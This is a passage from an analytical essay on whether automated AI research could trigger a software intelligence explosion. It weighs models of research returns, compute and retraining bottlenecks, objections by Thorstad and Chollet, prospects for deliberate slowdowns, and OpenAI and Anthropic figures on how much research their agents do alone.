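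The threshold of 1 is well inside that final range. They conclude that a software-only explosion "seems at least decently likely" if AI fully automates the research and nobody intervenes, but that one can't be confident either way. I doubt the measurements support even that much, because each of the three adjustments is a judgement that could move r by about as much as the distance between the central estimate and the threshold.

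The data have weaknesses too. Counting researchers ignores changes in how good they are. *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) estimates r for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models, and its ranges also include values above and below 1. It describes the available measures of research inputs and outputs as very imperfect. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* adds that the simple model assumes progress comes only from thinking. If experiments matter too, and better software doesn't greatly reduce the resources they need, the model overstates the case for an explosion.

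The value of r also cannot stay above 1 forever, because there must be a limit to how capable AI can become on a fixed set of chips, and r falls to zero at that limit. Eth and Davidson see no reason why the limit should be only slightly above human level. They add that the sooner AI automates the research, the less time r will have had to fall.

The paper's illustrations of speed leave out the loss from parallel work. This in effect sets λ to 1 and makes the effect of any given r look more dramatic. At r = 1.2, each doubling would take 89% as long as the last, instead of 93% with the loss included. If the first doubling takes one month, an r of 3 gives later doublings of 19, 12 and 7.6 days, and even an r of 0.7 gives a roughly thirtyfold gain in a bit under a year. The paper very loosely compares that gain to the present pace of AI progress from better software and more hardware combined,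 so a feedback loop that fizzles out could still produce one very eventful year.

Forethought's *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?*, by Davidson and Thomas Houlden, gives a probability of about 60% that a software intelligence explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about 20% that it would compress more than ten. The ten-year threshold is close to the definition used here, but the estimate assumes that AI has already automated AI research, and it counts only software improvements. Davidson and Houlden call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and say they don't put much faith in the specific numbers. A commenter on LessWrong objected that half the inputs to one key estimate were guesses from five AI company employees. The commenter also saw no justification for the value of λ, the parameter for diminishing returns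 to parallel labour, which has a large effect on speed. The 20% is therefore best read as two informed people's judgement.

### While people still do part of the research

The model above assumes that AI does all the research. At present people do much of it, so doubling software efficiency raises research effort by much less than double. We define s as the percentage by which research effort rises when software efficiency rises by 1%. It is 0 if AI contributes nothing and 1 if research is fully automated. The growth rate of A is then proportional to A^(sλ−β), and progress sustains its own acceleration if s × r is greater than 1.

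If r is 1.2, s must exceed 0.83. If r is 1, s must exceed 1, which is possible because better software can make each AI researcher more capable as well as cheaper to run.

Cunningham and colleagues use essentially this condition, but split s into two measurable parts, how many ECI points a gain in efficiency adds and how much research effort each point adds. Their rough calculation has three steps.

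1. Better algorithms have cut the computing needed for a given result about threefold a year. Research staff and chips have grown at about the same rate, so r is about 1.
2. A 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency adds about 0.065 ECI points.
3. For the loop to sustain itself, one ECI point must therefore raise research effort by about 15%.

Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7. Anthropic would be at the threshold if switching to 4.8 made its research 15% more productive.

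To estimate how much each point has raised productivity, Cunningham and colleagues compare Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scored 16 points lower. When Anthropic released 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. In a 2026 survey, Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% a point, whereas 15% a point would have compounded to more than ninefold. Even 9% is generous, because Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers very likely overestimated their gains, and people's labour is only one input to research.

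On these figures s is about 0.56, so the loop is not yet strong enough to sustain itself. If hiring and chip purchases stopped tomorrow, each doubling would take 12% longer than the last, even in the favourable case where r is 1.2. A shortage of computing power for experiments could lower s further.

The same paper says that the loop is probably getting stronger, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. An average over 16 points can hide a recent change like this. Suppose, for illustration, that productivity rose by half over the first twelve points and then from 1.5 to 4 times its starting level over the last four. The average would still be 9% a point, but each of the last four would have raised productivity by 28%, far above the threshold. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute going to internal coding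 agents had grown a hundredfold in six months, which at least shows that the company's use of AI in research was changing quickly.

The conclusion is also sensitive to r. Cunningham and colleagues list a 2026 estimate that algorithms improve tenfold a year once every stage of development is counted. Using that figure instead of threefold raises r to about 2.1 and lowers the threshold to about 7% a point, which the 9% would pass. A twofold productivity gain, or 4.4% a point, would still fall short. However, OpenAI's hundredfold increase suggests that research effort has lately been growing faster than threefold a year, which would lower r and raise the threshold. It is reasonable to conclude that the loop cannot yet sustain itself, but modest changes in these estimates could reverse that conclusion.

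Naam calculates that the loop would need to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, compared with about 1.8 times using the figures above. Much of that gap could come from different estimates of how much AI helps today. A METR survey of technical workers, which Cunningham and colleagues also cite, found self-reported productivity gains of 1.4 to 2 times. With those gains in place of Anthropic's fourfold gain, the same formula gives a required increase of 3.6 to 7.3 times, which overlaps with Naam's range.

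Naam's main evidence that AI helps less than people think is OpenAI's record of its own research tasks. Without human help, the company's models reached 80% success only on tasks that would take a person about 15 minutes. Naam would have expected about four hours for GPT-5.6 Sol, based on benchmark scores. But a model that needs frequent correction can still save a researcher a lot of time, so this result doesn't necessarily mean the feedback loop is weak. Naam expects AI to improve itself autonomously at some point, but doubts that this would lead to runaway improvement without a major conceptual breakthrough.

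Cunningham and colleagues' paper is dated 15 September 2026, and the OpenAI figures that Naam uses end in July, so neither calculation includes METR's November finding that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled. That finding alone would not settle whether the loop can sustain itself. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, shows that progress can be fast without amplifying itself, for instance because a company has bought more chips, and that a loop can pass the threshold before anyone notices a speed-up. Updating s would require measuring how much more research people get done with each new model than with the one before.

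A loop that passes the threshold might also improve only some abilities. Cunningham and colleagues point out that the loop can run on AI that is good at improving algorithms and little else. Agents might get better at speeding up training code, where a machine can check the result, while their judgement improves slowly in work that is harder to check. Algorithmic efficiency would then accelerate without a matching acceleration in AI's broader abilities.

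### Loops through chips, money and other companies

Software research is one of several feedback loops, and loops that are too weak to sustain themselves alone can do so together. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, an April 2026 National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) working paper by Davidson, Houlden and two other economists, gives the general rule. As Cunningham and colleagues describe it, the rule covers everything that accumulates, such as algorithms, chips and data. For each pair, the calculation includes how much faster one accumulates if there is 1% more of the other. It combines these effects into a single number, which must exceed 1 for growth to accelerate.

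A made-up example with two items shows how this works. Suppose 1% better algorithms raise the flow of further algorithmic improvements by 0.8% and the flow of new chips by 0.3%. Suppose 1% more chips raise the flow of new chips by 0.8% and the flow of algorithmic improvements by 0.3%. Each loop alone scores 0.8 and would fizzle. But if both stocks rise by 1%, both flows rise by 1.1%, so together they accelerate. (For readers who know linear algebra, the 1.1 is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of these numbers.)

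In Cunningham and colleagues' version of the rule for AI, the strength of the software loop plus the contributions of the loops in which AI earns money that buys chips and data must exceed 1. If the software loop is at 0.56, the others have to supply more than 0.44. Nobody knows whether they do, because that depends on five further quantities, including how much a gain in AI's abilities raises economic output or an AI company's revenue. Even if they do supply enough, their contribution would arrive slowly, and it wouldn't count as self-sustaining acceleration because it relies on more chips.

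Burtsev applies the same reasoning to companies. An improvement at one company spreads to others through publications, shared software and staff who change jobs, and some of the gains return to the first company. The industry can therefore pass the threshold even if every company is below it. A calculation from one company's data, like the one for Anthropic above, could miss this.

### Why infinity needs ever shorter generations

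The standard model has a feature that Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford University, thinks is misleading. In it, any growth that is faster than exponential reaches infinity at a finite date. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows that this comes from the form of the equation. (He uses the letter r for 1 + λ − β, so the first case above has an r of 1.1 in his notation.)

A slightly different formula can avoid the infinity. Suppose each of A AI researchers becomes a little more productive as the population grows, because they learn from one another's work. If each one's output rises with the logarithm of A, total progress is proportional to A × log A. A then grows faster than any exponential but remains finite at every date. Ord grants that only a narrow range of formulas behaves like this, and that a small loss from duplicated work could be enough to rule out this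 kind of growth.

Ord's more important correction is to include the delay before an improvement speeds up research. The standard equation assumes there is no delay, but in practice developers must first design, train and deploy the next model. Ord calls the length of this cycle the generation time. Suppose it is always six months, and each model's ability, on some scale, is the square of its predecessor's. Starting from 2, ability rises to 4, 16, 256 and then 65,536 after two years. This is far faster than exponential growth, but only finitely many generations have passed by any date, and each has added a finite amount. Ability therefore remains finite at every date, whatever the rate of improvement per generation.

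Suppose each generation takes half as long as the last, as in the earlier example of computer speeds, which Ord traces to a 1985 paper by Ray Solomonoff. If the first generation takes six months, infinitely many fit into one year, and ability reaches infinity even if each adds only one point. But the generations have to shorten quickly enough. If each lasts six months divided by its number in the sequence (6, 3, 2, 1.5, 1.2 months and so on), the lengths approach zero but their total grows without limit, so ability never reaches infinity.

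Ord's theorem therefore requires the generation times to add up to a finite total and the improvements to add up to an infinite one. Doing very well on one condition can't make up for failing the other.

Generation times probably can't fall to zero, but Eth and Davidson argue that they can fall a long way. In their example, a company that made training thirty times more efficient could make its next model ten times larger and still train it in a third of the time. Ord accepts that large reductions are possible but expects every kind of cycle to reach a minimum length. Some cycles, such as agents rewriting the software around a model, are already very short, but he thinks these would quickly run out of improvements if the model stayed the same.

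If each generation improves AI by a constant proportion, progress would speed up while automation shortens the cycle, grow exponentially at a steady, fast rate once the cycle can't get any shorter, and later level off. Burtsev reaches a similar limit with a different model. If every improvement leads to two more of the same size in the next cycle, the effect can at most double once per cycle, however many researchers or chips a company adds.

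Ord's August 2026 paper is mathematical, so the November measurements don't make it out of date, but it does affect how they should be interpreted. Ord points out that some measure of AI could grow by 10% one month, 20% the next, 30% the month after, and so on forever without reaching infinity, though many people would conclude from those figures that it was heading there. He also shows that measurements over a limited period can't confirm or rule out growth towards infinity without strong assumptions about the formula the growth follows. He thinks it may be good policy to require the leading companies to report their generation times.

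An intelligence explosion in the sense used here is still possible, because it requires only a finite amount of progress, ten years' worth in one year. Ord notes that a constant tenfold speed-up would deliver a decade of progress every year without changing the shape of the curve. If the number of chips is fixed and r is below 1, such a speed-up would fade long before the year ended, as the second case in the table shows. It might last long enough if the supply of chips grows fast.

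## Weighing what could slow or stop the loop

In the standard model, research effort is a single quantity that rises whenever AI software improves. In practice, research needs people, experiments, training runs and data, and a shortage of any one can hold back the rest. People can also decide to stop the loop.

### Tasks that stay human

Suppose AI makes 90% of research work 20 times faster and leaves the other 10% to humans at the old speed. A project that used to take 100 days now takes 4.5 days for the automated part and 10 for the human part, so research goes 6.9 times faster. Even if AI did its share instantly, the project would take 10 days, so the speed-up cannot exceed tenfold. An intelligence explosion requires a year of progress at ten times the old pace, which is equal to that limit.

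But the human share may not stay at 10%. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models a loop in which AI becomes able to do more of the research tasks (capability) and gets more done per chip on the tasks it already does (efficiency). The loop needs both. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that people still do end up holding back the research. If only capability improves, the company spreads the same chips over more tasks and gains no extra AI researchers.

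To estimate how fast the human share shrinks, Tadepalli assumes that research tasks vary in length the way METR's test tasks do, and that AI can do every task shorter than its time horizon and none longer. Each doubling then removes about 60% of the remaining human work. If humans start with 10% of the work, one doubling leaves them 4% and a second leaves 1.6%, which raises the ceiling from 10 to about 25 and then about 60. In the METR data he uses, the time horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023.

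The ceiling could be higher still if more AI work can partly make up for scarce human work, for instance by running many quick tests where an expert would have picked the best option. Under Tadepalli's central assumption about how well AI work can do this, a 10% human share gives a ceiling of about 370.

He expresses each condition as a number that must exceed 1. His central estimates are 3.45 for capability (95% range 0.6 to 8.2) and 1.07 for efficiency, his version of r. He drew the uncertain inputs at random 200,000 times. Both conditions held in 49% of the draws, only efficiency fell short in 37%, and only capability fell short in 7%. He warns that the 49% is not the probability of an explosion. The model leaves out the computing power that experiments need.

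If Tadepalli is right, the tasks left to humans are less of an obstacle than the low returns to research discussed in the previous section. I find his evidence weak because it assumes that a task's length determines how hard it is for AI. Deciding which of two projects to drop might take a researcher ten minutes and still be automated later than a week of coding. A few short tasks like that could keep the ceiling low even while the time horizon kept doubling.

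### Computing power for experiments

Researchers have to test most ideas about AI by training a model, and that takes chips. If the number of chips is fixed, millions of AI agents doing research might spend most of their time waiting for experiments.

How much this matters depends on whether labour and computing power are substitutes or complements. They are substitutes if plenty of one can make up for a shortage of the other, as when careful thought replaces a badly chosen experiment. They are complements if a shortage of one holds back the result however much there is of the other. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Tom Davidson, uses a standard formula from economics:

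speed of software progress = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

K is computing power for research and L is the amount of research labour, human or AI, with both set to 1 today. The number ρ (rho) measures how easily one replaces the other. If ρ is below zero, the two are complements, and no amount of labour can push research past a maximum speed. Economists more often quote the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1−ρ), which is below 1 for complements and above 1 for substitutes.

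Chan and colleagues' estimate of millions of AI researchers, against thousands of human ones today, suggests about a thousandfold increase in labour. With computing power fixed, the formula gives these speeds, as multiples of today's:

| ρ | σ | Speed with 1,000 times the labour | Maximum speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 32 | none |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 18 | 1,024 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 10 | 32 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
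| −1 | 0.5 | 2 | 2 |

By the previous section's figures, an intelligence explosion without new chips needs about 30 doublings of software efficiency in a year, or 19 times the recent pace. That pace is impossible if ρ is below about −0.24. Estimates of ρ from the wider economy run from −1.2 to −0.15, and most of them are too low for such an explosion. In a post that Davidson quotes, Epoch AI used an elasticity of 0.7 from American manufacturing and concluded that a software-only explosion would stall before efficiency had improved tenfold.

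Factories may be a poor guide to AI research. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure σ for AI research directly. They looked at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, when computing power became much cheaper relative to salaries. If companies respond to such a change by buying far more computing power per employee, computing power and employees are probably substitutes. This method gave a σ of 2.58, which would mean that computing power is hardly a bottleneck.

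The second calculation counts experiments close in size to the largest training runs, instead of raw computing power. Such experiments have become more expensive because the largest runs have grown so much. This calculation gives a σ of −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

Whitfill and Wu do not claim to know which calculation is right. They have only 27 observations, each covering one company for one year. They also had to assume that every company always used a third as much computing power for research as for training, a ratio that comes from a news report about OpenAI in 2024. If the true ratio changed over time, both results could be wrong, and the second could be badly wrong.

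Davidson has several replies to the sceptics. Economists estimate ρ from situations where the ratio of labour to equipment varies by a factor of about two, while an explosion would change it by a factor of thousands or more. Their data also show the effect of adding workers, but not of making them cleverer. In a survey he cites, the median guess of eight AI researchers was that a company would progress about six times faster if all its researchers were as good as its best one than if all were average. Better algorithms also reduce the computing power each experiment needs, so a company can run more experiments on the same chips.

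A sceptic can answer that only experiments near the largest scale count, and that the number of those stays fixed. Davidson points out that the world's capacity for such experiments fell over the past decade, because the largest training runs grew faster than the total supply of chips, but algorithmic progress didn't slow. This is a good reply to the extreme view that only these experiments matter, but a weaker one to a moderate version, because the leading companies' share of the world's chips may have grown, so their own capacity may have fallen much less.

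Davidson's best guess is that ρ lies between −0.2 and 0, partly because he finds a maximum speed below 10 implausible. He gives a 10-40% chance that software could increase effective computing power for training at least 100,000-fold in under a year without more hardware. That is about 17 doublings, little more than half the number needed for an explosion here.

Even if we knew ρ, the answer would still depend on the weights, which the formula sets equal. If computing power had a weight of a quarter, the maximum speed at ρ = −0.4 would be 32 instead of 5.7. The lower weight would suit a company that has plenty of chips today but too few good researchers to use them well. Since nobody has measured ρ or the weight properly, I treat the need to run experiments as the most serious technical obstacle to an explosion with fixed chips, though it leaves plenty of room for a several-fold speed-up.

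### The time needed to train each new model

A better training method doesn't make the AIs doing the research cleverer until the company uses it to train a new model. If training always takes three months, there can be at most four rounds in a year. To fit ten years of progress at the 2024-25 pace into that year, each round would have to deliver two and a half years' worth.

Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), also by Davidson, concludes that retraining would not stop progress from accelerating. As in Eth and Davidson's earlier example, a company can use part of each gain to shorten the next training run, though each model then improves less than it could have. If each run takes half as long as the last, runs of 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 weeks take less than six months in total.

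The delay depends on how soon companies start shortening their training runs. In his theoretical analysis, Davidson assumes that runs are already very short when the fast phase begins. His spreadsheet model, which doesn't include this assumption, gives longer delays. So retraining probably can't prevent an explosion, but it could easily delay one past the end of 2028, or spread ten years of progress over two years instead of one.

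### Research taste and work that no machine can check

Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and other organisations in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Fifteen distinguished between coming up with research ideas and carrying them out, and they often expected coming up with ideas to be harder for AI. Two thought the hard part was recognising good ideas, since AI can already produce any number of ideas. One PhD student added that a few exceptional ideas matter far more than the rest, while models tend to learn what is typical.

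These interviews are over a year old, and AI has improved since then. Cunningham and colleagues report that, in a comparison by Anthropic, Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than people 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for the company's 2025 models. This is evidence against a permanent barrier, although Anthropic was testing its own product.

Poor taste in choosing ideas also need not stop the loop, because a company can test more of them. If one in 50 of a good researcher's ideas is useful, and one in 200 of an AI's, the AI needs four times as many experiments to find the same number of useful ideas. Those extra experiments need more computing power, so poor taste is a problem only if chips are scarce.

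Work whose quality nobody can check automatically is a harder obstacle to get around. In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) argues that much of the recent progress came from training models on problems with checkable answers, especially in code and mathematics, and that this doesn't show they are gaining the other abilities that self-improvement needs. He describes an experiment in which agents received the research questions from unpublished papers and had to design and run their own studies. The researchers who wrote those papers judged the results. The agents handled the engineering but kept following approaches that had clearly failed.

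The usual answer, that AI research is unusually easy to check, is right for some of the work. According to Cunningham and colleagues, checking improvements to how efficiently a finished model runs takes few resources, while checking new model designs takes many. We should therefore expect AI to speed up the efficiency work sooner, which could produce one of the growth spurts described earlier.

### Data, chips and electricity

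AI models need far more examples than people do to learn a skill. If a model needs millions of examples of each job, companies could take years or decades to collect them, however fast the algorithms improve. Forethought takes this objection seriously but doubts it would stop an intelligence explosion from accelerating.

In interviews by Field and colleagues, five researchers named data as a limit and eleven named computing power. Cunningham and colleagues describe an argument that most progress in algorithms is really progress in data. Some improvements to data, such as filtering bad text out of the training material, work only once. Companies can keep making others, such as new practice tasks with automatic marking, and AI can help write them. A shortage of data is thus more likely to hold back AI's abilities in medicine or management than in AI research, where automatic marking is easier.

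A shortage of chips would not stop a loop driven only by better software, but it would remove a large source of today's progress. Tadepalli uses an estimate that software accounts for 46% of the growth in time horizons and computing power for the rest. If that is right and computing power stopped growing, time horizons would double about every 285 days instead of every 131, until faster research made up the difference.

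Better software may depend on more chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that algorithms for the main stage of training have improved by about 2.5 times a year at the largest scale but only 1.5 times at small scale. Some improvements help only in very large training runs, so if the runs stop growing, even a very good new algorithm might achieve little. But researchers may have found algorithms that suit large runs because they expected large runs. They might find a different kind if chips were scarce, though no experiment has settled this.

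The total computing power of the world's AI chips has recently grown about 3.3-fold a year. If chips did 40% more work per unit of electricity each year (an invented figure), sustaining that growth would still require power use to rise about 2.4-fold a year, or roughly thirtyfold in four years. This growth has to slow at some point, and money could run short before electricity does, since spending cannot outgrow the economy for long.

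Cunningham and colleagues report that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026, and that projects cancelled over three years were worth $85 billion. That $85 billion is only about 12% of what Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend in 2026 alone. Physical shortages therefore look unlikely to be a severe constraint before the end of 2028. They matter more for 2030, because an intelligence explosion that needs rapidly growing supplies of chips would have to overcome them.

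### Two objections in principle

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) that the burden of proof is on people who predict an explosion. Roughly, his case is:

1. The hypothesis requires AI's intelligence to grow at an accelerating rate for a long time.
2. Sustained growth of that kind is rare, so the claim needs very strong evidence.
3. Good ideas get harder to find. Doubling the density of computer chips now takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.
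4. Bottlenecks and physical limits make a slowdown more likely still.
5. The usual arguments for an explosion are too weak to overcome all this.

The third step is the most concrete, but it doesn't count against the loop by itself. Chip density kept doubling because the industry kept adding researchers, and an AI company could add them far faster by running more copies of its models. The standard model already accounts for new ideas getting harder to find, through the parameter β, so anyone who uses that model and then lowers their probability for the same reason is counting it twice. I think the second step is the strongest. It is a good reason to start from a low probability, but it doesn't determine how much evidence should be enough to raise it.

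Chalmers answered a version of this objection in 2010, arguing that small differences in design ability can produce large differences in what people design. His example compared Alan Turing with an average person. This shows that one increase in ability can greatly improve what people design, but not that later increases would do the same, as an explosion requires.

In *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017), the AI researcher François Chollet argues that the hypothesis misunderstands intelligence. He says intelligence depends on a body, an environment and a culture as well as a brain, and most of what people can do comes from tools and knowledge that civilisation has built up. He concludes that a much better brain in the same surroundings would achieve only a little more. He adds that science already improves itself, because discoveries help scientists make more discoveries,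 yet it advances at a roughly steady pace while the resources going into it grow exponentially.

In a reply that same year, Yudkowsky argued that humans and chimpanzees lived in much the same world, but only humans went to the Moon. Surroundings therefore can't explain everything, and a better mind can create better surroundings. AI models also start with much of civilisation's written knowledge, so they don't have to rebuild it.

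I think the reply rebuts the claim that surroundings set a fixed limit on intelligence, but not the claim that they limit how fast it can improve. An AI researcher's surroundings are mainly a data centre and a queue of experiments, so Chollet's objection becomes a question of how well labour can replace computing power. The evidence above doesn't settle that question.

### Deliberate limits

Chalmers thought that active prevention and a lack of will were more serious obstacles than technical ones. Both OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their work in 2026, so leading companies will sometimes stop when they are worried. But a pause of a few weeks delays the loop without changing its strength, and it is too short to count as a slowdown here. A longer pause by one company might only let another take the lead.

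Dario Amodei addressed his call for a slower pace to all the leading companies. Support from three of them makes a joint slowdown more plausible than if every company distrusted the idea. But supporting it requires little of a company until it has to give up a training run while a rival continues. Jensen Huang's opposition matters less directly, because Nvidia dominates the market for AI chips but doesn't decide how its customers use them.

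President Trump's opposition matters more. His term runs until January 2029, so a compulsory American slowdown before the end of 2028 would probably require him to change his mind. That is possible. Cunningham and colleagues note that his administration responded to Claude Mythos Preview with new policies, despite its earlier hands-off approach. The 2030 deadline also allows almost two years under another president.

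Governments would also have to notice the loop in time, and an explosion that takes a year might be half over before a government agreed that it had begun. Of the 20 interviewees who gave Field and colleagues a clear answer, half expected companies to keep models to themselves once the models could do AI research, and only a fifth expected a public release. The interviewees disagreed about whether fixed limits on self-improving AI would work, partly because a precise limit may miss the real danger and a vague one is hard to enforce.

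A serious accident or a company's own fear of losing control could change all this quickly. I roughly estimate a 20% chance of a deliberate slowdown lasting several months by the end of 2028, and 35% by the end of 2030. These are political judgements, and someone who follows politics closely could reasonably halve or double the first figure. The chance of interrupting an explosion already under way is probably lower, unless the early stages are slow or frightening enough for people outside the companies to act.

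## Judging how much AI research agents do without people

The strength of the feedback loop depends partly on how much AI research agents can already do alone. Companies have published many figures on this since mid-2026, but news reports often fail to distinguish how much researchers use agents, how often an agent finishes a task without help, and who comes up with the ideas. These can change separately. For example, a researcher could run twenty agents all night, discard most of their work, and still have come up with all the important ideas.

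### Agents now run for more hours than people work

The most detailed figures come from OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published on 18 November 2026. In October, the median researcher there used $2,400 worth of agents a day at the prices OpenAI charges outside customers, 62% more than in September. At the 90th percentile, daily use was $23,000, about double the September figure. An earlier OpenAI report with the same main title, published on 6 September 2026, put the median at a little over $600 in mid-August, so median use roughly quadrupled in two months.

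OpenAI also counts agent-workdays, each equal to eight hours of an agent running. Until June, its agents ran for fewer hours in total than its researchers worked. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026), each researcher now runs 5.7 agent-workdays per calendar day, 11 times as many as in May. Two-thirds of researchers have had at least four agents running at once.

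None of this measures output, because an agent that spends eight hours on a hopeless approach adds as much to the total as one that solves the problem in that time. OpenAI did find that its researchers were running more experiments per person than ever, but it also had far more computing power to run them on.

The researchers value the agents. OpenAI asked them how much of their team's staff they would give up to keep the best agents for three months, and the median answer was 40%. When a separate question asked about their team's computing power, the median was 30%. These trades were hypothetical, so no team actually lost staff or computing power. Infobae reports that 27 out of 28 researchers preferred the newest internal model to a mid-career human engineer equipped with a model from 2024.

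### How often agents finish a task alone

Between March and October, OpenAI's estimate of unassisted success rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%.

Success rates differ greatly by type of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% of those that involved launching one, and 25% of those that involved writing code for inference, which means running a finished model for its users. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian summary of the report, also gives rates of 72% for answering technical questions and 29% for building environments for training and testing models.

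According to its September report, OpenAI estimated agents' success rates up to July by having an AI classifier judge the outcome of each session from its records. OpenAI grouped the tasks by the estimated time a person would need and left out sessions with an uncertain outcome. The success rates included tasks where a person had stepped in, which happened at least once in over half of the successful tasks estimated to take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI updated the method for November, so the earlier and November figures don't form a single trend.

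The 46% covers only tasks that researchers chose to give to an agent. They presumably don't assign many tasks they expect it to fail, so the success rate on all research tasks of that length is probably lower. If the November method also drops uncertain outcomes, it will tend to leave out open-ended work, where success is often unclear.

A classifier may also accept work that an expert would reject. In August 2025, METR (2025) gave real software tasks to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose solutions passed the project maintainers' own tests 38% of the time. METR staff checked some of the passing solutions by hand and found that all of them needed changes before a project could use them. Models have improved greatly since then, but TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that work that looks finished can still contain mistakes that take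 people a lot of effort to correct.

OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate. Suppose they delegate only monitoring and inference coding, and agents' success rates stay at 79% for monitoring and 25% for inference coding. If monitoring grows from 30% to 60% of the delegated work, the overall success rate rises from 41% to 57%.

The September report found a shift like this. Between January and August, researchers' use of agents grew notably for technical help and for monitoring, the two kinds of work agents now do best. But a change in the mix is unlikely to explain the whole rise. With the same two fixed rates, going from 25% to 46% would require monitoring to grow from none of the work to 39% of it. The mix can also make progress look smaller, because people give better agents harder tasks, including tasks that are harder without being longer. Agents have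 probably improved a good deal since March, but these figures can't show by how much. OpenAI could measure the improvement by giving every new model the same set of old tasks.

### Who came up with the ideas

OpenAI asked its researchers who had come up with the central ideas behind two recent models. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September, the staff who worked on pretraining (the long first stage, in which a model learns from a huge body of data) credited all of the ideas to people, though agents had helped implement them.

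For GPT-6.2 Astra, two months later, the pretraining staff described developing ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Infobae reports that one researcher credited Codex with key insights. Another said the main idea was his own, but it worked well only after Codex suggested a change. For both models, researchers in post-training (the later stages of training) and safety monitoring credited people with every idea they named.

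This is a small change, and the evidence for it relies on people's memories of who said what in a long conversation. Researchers may give themselves too much credit, or describe a routine suggestion as an insight because it came from a machine. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also says the latest models had meaningful design input from AI, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits, Warns Of Major Breakthroughs*.

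People still make almost all the decisions about what to work on. In the September report, high-level planning made up very little of the text that agents produced. Researchers say agents still lack research taste, though one researcher had no confidence that people would stay ahead for long.

Anthropic's best-known result on research taste doesn't show that Claude has better judgement than the company's staff. In the comparison described earlier, Claude Mythos Preview chose a better next step than a human researcher 64% of the time. But Anthropic had picked those 129 moments because the researcher was about to take a wrong turn, and another Claude model judged the answers. At 127 other moments, where the researcher's choice was good, the models did better only about 20% of the time. The test does show that newer models do better than older ones on the same moments.

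How much this matters depends on where progress comes from. Anthropic argues that breakthroughs are years apart, that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, and that agents do this work well. If so, research could go much faster even if people still supplied nearly all the ideas.

### What Anthropic's percentages leave out

Anthropic's most quoted figure is the share of its code that Claude writes, which rose from the low single digits before February 2025 to more than 80% in May 2026. The figure counts lines merged into the company's production code. Anthropic considers it conservative because the remainder includes code that ordinary programs generated. Its leaders have also quoted a figure of 90% or more, which also counts scripts and experimental code.

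The share of code lines written by AI doesn't show who decided what the code should do or who checked it. It also counts every line equally, though a few lines that change how a model learns can matter more than thousands that tidy up a tool. The typical engineer at Anthropic merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but the company says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. People now struggle to review code as fast as Claude writes it.

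Anthropic's other measure is closer to research. It tracks the share of the company's AI research and development that Claude "leads", which Infobae explains as meaning that Claude can complete most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. That share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August 2026, according to ratings made by Anthropic's own models. No task in the study ran without supervision.

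So the 26% leaves out the choice of task and doesn't measure how much time the supervision takes. Even if it corresponded to 26% of the staff's working hours and supervision took no time, research would go at most 1.35 times faster, unless Claude also sped up the other 74%. It surely does speed up some of that, so the share that Claude leads could overstate or understate the overall effect.

The two companies' success rates also can't show whose agents are better. Anthropic reports that Claude succeeded at 76% of the most open-ended coding tasks in May, up 50 percentage points in six months, while OpenAI's agents succeeded at 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks in October. Anthropic sorts tasks by how open-ended they are and OpenAI sorts them by length, each company uses its own AI judge, and each company's staff choose which tasks to delegate.

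### A problem with a score and a problem without one

Agents have taken on whole research projects outside their normal work, with very different results. In April 2026, Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, which was whether a weak model can reliably supervise the training of a stronger one. Methods can be scored by how much they close the gap between the weak model's own performance and what the strong model achieves when it trains on correct answers. If those were 60% and 80%, for example, a method that got the strong model to 70% would close half of the gap.

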